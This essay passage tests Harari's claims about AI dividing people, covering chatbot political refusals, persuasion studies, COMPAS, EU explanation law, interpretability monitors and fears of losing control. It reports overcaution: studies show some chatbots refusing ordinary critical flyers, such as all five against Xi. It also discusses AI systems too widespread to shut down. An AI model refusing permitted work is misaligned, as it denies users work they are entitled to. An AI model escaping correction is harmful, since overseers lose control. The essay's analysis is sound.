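On some requests, chatbots respond to users outside China much as they do to users inside it, although the cocoon picture assumes a recognisable difference. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten commercial models, most of them American, by requesting flyers and poems that criticised various governments. The Board, which independently reviews Meta's content decisions, sent the requests from Australia. On average, the models refused 34 per cent of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14 per cent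 of those about freer countries.

Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that American chatbots differed in what they refused to write. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick each refused all five requests for a protest flyer against Xi and produced all five against Donald Trump. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for critical material about any country.

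The Board used only a few prompts, and newer models may behave differently. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that the Tiananmen protests were violently suppressed. Ten of the models handled these claims much like other political topics. Claude Opus 5 complied with requests involving them more often (83 per cent) than with requests involving harmless political claims (70 per cent).

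Buyl and colleagues also found differences between models from the same country. Google's Gemini was more favourable to political figures associated with inclusion and sustainability, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's leaned more towards the United States and Europe, and Baidu's more towards China and Russia, perhaps because Baidu builds for the Chinese market. The main dimension of disagreement across all 19 models ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism and accounted for 55 per cent of the variation. Criticism of China fell mainly on a second dimension, which accounted for 11 per cent. When Buyl and colleagues grouped the models by region, those from Arab countries differed most from the rest.

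These findings make the idea of a world split into two cocoons look too simple. They don't prove that the gap between Gemini and Grok is wider than the gap between American and Chinese models, because Buyl and colleagues didn't compare the two gaps directly.

### From different answers to divided peoples

Zhang (2025) compared three Chinese chatbots with ChatGPT and Claude and writes that their differing answers contribute to "fractured realities". For the answers to have that effect, people would have to ask chatbots about politics, rely on chatbots from one country, believe the answers and not hear otherwise from friends or newspapers.

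At least some users seem to ask chatbots about politics. Waight and colleagues found political questions in Chinese among real ChatGPT conversations. Whether users can easily compare answers from American and Chinese chatbots depends heavily on where they live. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, so comparing answers takes effort there. Some Chinese users may not want to. Interviewees in Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* felt safer with domestic tools because they believed their data would stay in China. People outside China face far fewer obstacles. Jiang's *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek* reports a survey in which 71 per cent of American and 87 per cent of EU respondents were willing to use Chinese models. People willing to use DeepSeek for code may never ask both it and ChatGPT the same question about Taiwan, but outside China they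 can. If there is a cocoon, it is therefore much tighter around users in China than around those in the United States.

We would also need to know how much chatbots add to existing censorship. People in China had censored news and search results long before they had chatbots, so a censored chatbot might barely change their picture of the world. Pan and Xu expect the most harm to people who know little about a subject and ask in good faith, since people who already know about Liu Xiaobo lose little when a chatbot refuses to discuss him.

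Buyl and colleagues, Pan and Xu, and Liu and colleagues all measured what models produce, not what users come to believe. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) did measure users' beliefs. The study randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to talk with the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 or one of five American models, either about policy proposals or, as a control, about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44 per cent of participants said they had changed their views. Overall, the six models did not differ significantly in how they moved opinion. This is mildly reassuring about DeepSeek, but the proposals concerned American politics and the design of chatbots, subjects on which Beijing has few official positions to protect.

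Other experiments show that chatbots can persuade people when they argue a case. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes one in which conversations shifted participants by about 10 points during the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025. In another, with nearly 77,000 participants, answers dense with factual claims moved opinions whether or not the claims were accurate. A slanted answer full of confident detail could plausibly have the same effect. A refusal contains no claims, so it could affect users only through the information it leaves out.

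To test the cocoon claim directly, researchers would randomly assign people to a Chinese or an American chatbot, have them ask about Taiwan or Xinjiang, and question them again some weeks later. They would need participants in both countries, and the Chinese half of the study would be very hard to run.

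## Opaque algorithms: whether people are shut out of decisions about their lives

In the human–AI sense of the silicon curtain, algorithms that nobody understands help decide who gets a mortgage, a job or a prison term, and everybody ends up subject to them. Someone outside China who distrusts a chatbot's answer can ask a different chatbot, but a person whose bank or court relies on an algorithm usually has to live with the result.

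An algorithm is opaque, or a "black box", when people can't get an explanation of its decisions that they can understand. One possible reason is trade secrecy. The company understands its system but won't tell outsiders how it works, though a judge can order it to. Another is complexity. Engineers can inspect every number in the system, but there are too many for them to turn into reasons. A third is that the system may reason in a way no human could follow, even with a perfect explanation. Only this third kind of opacity would divide all humans from AI in the full sense Harari describes.

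### Move 37

Harari's favourite example of an unfathomable machine is AlphaGo, a program from Google's lab DeepMind that played the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016. It learned from more than 30 million moves by expert players and then from millions of games against itself, according to Founding Fuel's *As machines become more intelligent they also become unpredictable*. Its developers hadn't written rules for good play. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the centre-right of the board, where hardly any professional would have played. AlphaGo won, and its makers couldn't explain why it had chosen that move.

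DeepMind's researchers could partly explain move 37. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest plausible moves and another to estimate who was winning, and it combined them with a search through thousands of possible continuations. When the researchers looked up the calculations afterwards, they found that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing the move at about one in ten thousand, but its search had favoured the move anyway. They couldn't extract the sort of reason a Go teacher would give.

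So move 37 was hard to explain because the program was complex. DeepMind had every number in it, and a court order would have produced only those numbers. It's less clear that AlphaGo's reasoning was beyond human understanding. Professional players have since studied its games and can roughly explain the move, which gave up territory near the edge in return for influence over the centre. Their explanation may not match what the program calculated, but players can learn from it, and professionals now play similar moves themselves.

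### The secret score in Wisconsin

The Loomis case involves much more ordinary software. In 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, chased a car involved in a drive-by shooting and arrested the driver, Eric Loomis. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge ordered a report that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that rates from one to ten how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Jeffries writes in *I, Algorithm*, a review of *Nexus*, that defendants answer 137 questions, including whether a hungry person has a right to steal. COMPAS rated Loomis a high risk, and the judge gave him six years.

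The company behind COMPAS treats its formula as a trade secret, so Loomis could see his scores but not how the program had reached them. His lawyer asked for leniency partly because Loomis had suffered abuse in foster homes as a child. A risk formula could easily give a higher risk score for the same childhood, and nobody in the courtroom could tell whether COMPAS did.

Loomis appealed, and Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled against him in 2016. The justices reasoned that he could check the answers and records that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. Loomis had earlier convictions, and his plea deal let the judge treat the allegations about the shooting as true. The judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. That makes the case weaker evidence for Harari, since the score may not have affected the sentence. The justices also barred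 judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required a written warning that the formula is secret. It's hard to see how a judge should use that warning, since it gives a reason to discount the score but doesn't indicate by how much.

The secrecy probably hid nothing that a human couldn't have understood. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, 2018) found that COMPAS was right about 65 per cent of the time on defendants from one Florida county, and that a formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions did about as well. Wisconsin could therefore have removed the opacity by making the company disclose its method to the defence, or by choosing a tool with a published formula, as some American courts do when deciding whom to release before trial.

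### What European law requires

The European Union has gone further in requiring companies to explain their decisions. Its data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers argued for years about what that phrase meant, and in February 2025 the EU Court of Justice interpreted it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

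In this case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer, whom the Court calls CK, a contract costing only ten euros a month, because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria suggested that CK might not pay. CK asked how the firm had reached that result. The Court ruled that the firm must explain, in a form CK can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough. The Court suggested that the firm might instead explain how far different data would have changed the result. For example, CK might learn that six months at the same address was too short to pass but two years would have been enough.

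A firm can still claim a trade secret, but it must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which weighs the firm's interest against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. This rule handles trade secrecy well. If Wisconsin had followed it, a judge would at least have examined the COMPAS formula before denying Loomis access to it.

But the GDPR right would not have helped Loomis even in Europe, because separate rules govern criminal justice. The right also covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. In an earlier case in 2023, the Court made the right harder to evade by treating a credit score as itself a decision when a lender relies on it heavily. The right may still not apply if an employee genuinely weighs the score against other evidence.

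Complexity is another limit. A bank that uses a large neural network can rerun CK's application with a longer stay at the same address and truthfully report that the answer changes, but it may not know why the address matters so much. CK then knows what to change, but neither CK nor the bank knows whether the address matters for a sensible reason.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to remedy the opacity that comes from complexity by explaining what happens inside an AI model. Its most ambitious goal has been a complete account of how a model gets from input to output. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reports that this has proved difficult and that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic is shifting towards safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months.

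Researchers have had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. These tools take the numbers active inside a model at some moment and produce a sentence about what those numbers represent. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

A tool like this could help a lender's auditor. If an applicant's postcode kept producing internal activity that the tool translated as a reference to ethnicity, the auditor would know to investigate that link. The tool is a much less reliable way to tell CK why the application failed. A translation can be convincing but wrong, and CK couldn't check it, since only someone with access to the model can run the tool. If CK accepted a false explanation, CK would stop asking for the real one, which might be worse than getting no explanation.

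For many decisions about people, an easier remedy is to use a simple model from the start. Dressel and Farid's result suggests that a court would lose little accuracy by doing so, at least when predicting reoffending. Where that holds, institutions that use a complex model do so by choice and could use a simple one instead.

### Checking an answer without understanding it

If a machine's reasoning were beyond human understanding, disclosure and interpretability wouldn't help much, but people could still check its results. This can work well in mathematics. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), along with a version in Lean, a program that checks whether every step follows from earlier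 ones by fixed rules of logic. The Lean version was ready the day after the models found the proof.

Whether Lean accepts a proof doesn't depend on how the proof was found. A mathematician who doesn't know why the model tried one approach and not another can still be sure that the theorem is true, provided that the statement in Lean really is the conjecture, which a human has to confirm. Mathematicians can also read the proof, and will learn more if they do.

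Loomis's sentence can't be checked the way Lean checks a mathematical proof, because judges don't agree on whether a sentence should punish a past crime or prevent a future one, while mathematicians do agree on what counts as a proof. Even the narrower question of whether he would reoffend can't be tested cleanly, because prison itself affects whether he does. Similarly, a bank that refuses CK a loan never finds out whether CK would have repaid it. A score of seven out of ten is a probability, so no single person's later behaviour can show that it was wrong.

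People can check for patterns across many decisions. Statisticians can test whether defendants with the same score reoffend at the same rate, whatever their race, and a bank can lend to a few randomly chosen applicants whom its model would reject, to see whether they repay. These checks are worth doing because they could expose a bad model, but they wouldn't show CK whether this particular refusal was fair. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Sentencing is a highly open-ended task, so AI's success in mathematics is a poor reason to trust it with sentencing.

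### Machines, firms and officials

Those successes settle one argument about Harari's *Nexus* in favour of his claim that AI can create new ideas by itself. In 2024 Splice Today's *Yuval Noah Harari Cries Wolf in His New Book on AI* objected that language models only chop up existing text and glue "the resulting confetti back together". But experts had failed to settle the local smoothing conjecture for 35 years, so the existing text contained no finished answer for a model to copy.

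However, a model can produce new ideas without ruling anyone. A better criticism of Harari is that the word "overlords" obscures the people in charge. In Wisconsin, people wrote the COMPAS formula, kept it secret and passed the sentence. People are also in charge in an example from *Nexus* that Australian Book Review quotes, in which Iran uses facial recognition to catch women without headscarves in private cars and texts them a threat within seconds, too fast for an official to review the message. The women still know which law they have broken and which government made it, and understanding the software better wouldn't help them.

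The magazine's critic also cites Robodebt, an Australian scheme for catching people who had claimed too much welfare, and blames flawed AI algorithms. The central flaw was bad arithmetic. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which they had truthfully reported no income and claimed benefits. The government then demanded money back. The method was easy to understand, but people were still shut out because officials left it to them to prove the calculation wrong.

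Some critics suspect that the talk of overlords suits the technology companies. Immerwahr (2024), in *Yuval Noah Harari’s Apocalyptic Vision*, his review for The Atlantic, describes Silicon Valley's reverence for Harari, noting that Bill Gates endorsed *Sapiens* and Mark Zuckerberg promoted it. He also asks whether an alarming warning helps anyone avoid the danger, and The Week quotes him on Harari's "taste for provocative simplifications". Critics had a new reason for suspicion in November 2026, when Harari appeared with Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026). Microsoft owns the magazine. The two men discussed whether much greater intelligence will help us understand ourselves or make the world harder to comprehend, a question close to the human–AI curtain. A week later Kalaycı (2026), in *Harari ve Suleyman’ın Yapay Zekâ Beklentisi*,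 placed them both in the same ideological camp, with Harari representing bourgeois history-writing and Suleyman monopoly capital.

Being popular with executives doesn't make Harari wrong, and he does criticise their companies. In Mladina's interview *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (August 2026), he argues that people should fear American technology firms more than killer robots. Humans also still have a large role in his account of AI bureaucrats, and they built the institutions involved. In the Noema interview he told Gardels that even in war people may pull the trigger, "but the orders will come from the AI bureaucrats".

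Harari's best evidence that machines can do more than carry out their owners' wishes comes from social media. Executives set their algorithms to increase the time people spent on the platforms, and the algorithms did so by promoting outrage, which Harari stresses nobody had asked for. He seems right about how it began. But once the executives could see the effect, they chose to keep the same target, so what happened afterwards is weaker evidence of machines acting by themselves.

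Harari was more careful about the war in Gaza. He told Gardels that everyone he had spoken to agreed that AI had sped up the Israeli army's search for targets, but they disagreed about who was really giving the orders. Some said soldiers bombed what the AI selected with very little review. Others said analysts examined the evidence for each target before an attack. Harari didn't know whom to believe and thought practice had probably varied during the war. The software could have been the same in both accounts. Its power depended on how much time commanders gave their analysts, and commanders can be held responsible for that decision.

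In *HARARI’S 2030s*, the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek (2026) also questions AI agency. He shares Harari's premise that humanity as we knew it is ending, as language starts to act independently of the people who speak it. But he doubts that language still works as language without a subject, someone who means it. He also argues that human decisions involve an unconscious and what Freud called the death drive, which Žižek describes as the ability to choose nothing. He leaves open how far AI has any of this.

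Harari can reply that his definition of an agent requires much less, and that CK lost the ten-euro contract whether or not the credit software has an unconscious. Žižek's doubt matters more for deciding who is responsible when something goes wrong. If there is no subject inside the machine, it can't be blamed or punished, and responsibility falls on whoever installed it. Calling machines "overlords" obscures this because it implies that they are in charge.

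### How fast institutions hand over decisions

Harari's remarks on timing vary. In August 2026 he told The Economist that humanity could lose control of AI as early as 2028, according to a Russian translation, ИноСМИ's *ИИ нас победит* (2026). In October, in a conversation published by The Nerve, Maria Ressa asked him how much time was left to act, and he answered, "Nobody has any idea". In November the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi reported his view that nobody can predict the next decade. These remarks are compatible if 2028 is only an early possibility, but governments can plan very little around them.

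Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and think its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. On this view, before a hospital or court hands its decisions to a better model, somebody has to buy the system, rewrite the procedures and accept the liability, and people can demand an explanation at each step. All three writers want institutional reform and regard society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

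This is closer to Harari's view than it sounds, since he also sees the danger inside institutions and wants new ones to contain it. They differ over whether slowness protects people. Loomis gives some reason to doubt that it does, because Wisconsin's courts were using COMPAS before the state's Supreme Court had worked out how judges could properly use it. Institutions can also be slow to correct mistakes. CK's question about a phone contract spent nearly three years at the Court of Justice alone, and a bank can replace its scoring model several times in that period.

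Harari's deeper worry is that mistakes will become impossible to correct. Technology companies say they could shut down a dangerous system. He told Gardels that this might work for a single malfunction but not for billions of AI bureaucrats spread through hospitals, schools and armies, because nobody could shut them all down at once. Australia was able to end Robodebt because benefit payments didn't depend on the debt system, and in 2020 the government promised to refund about A$720 million. An agency that had laid off its caseworkers and left every claim to a model would find it much harder to shut the model down, even if its officials understood what it was doing wrong.
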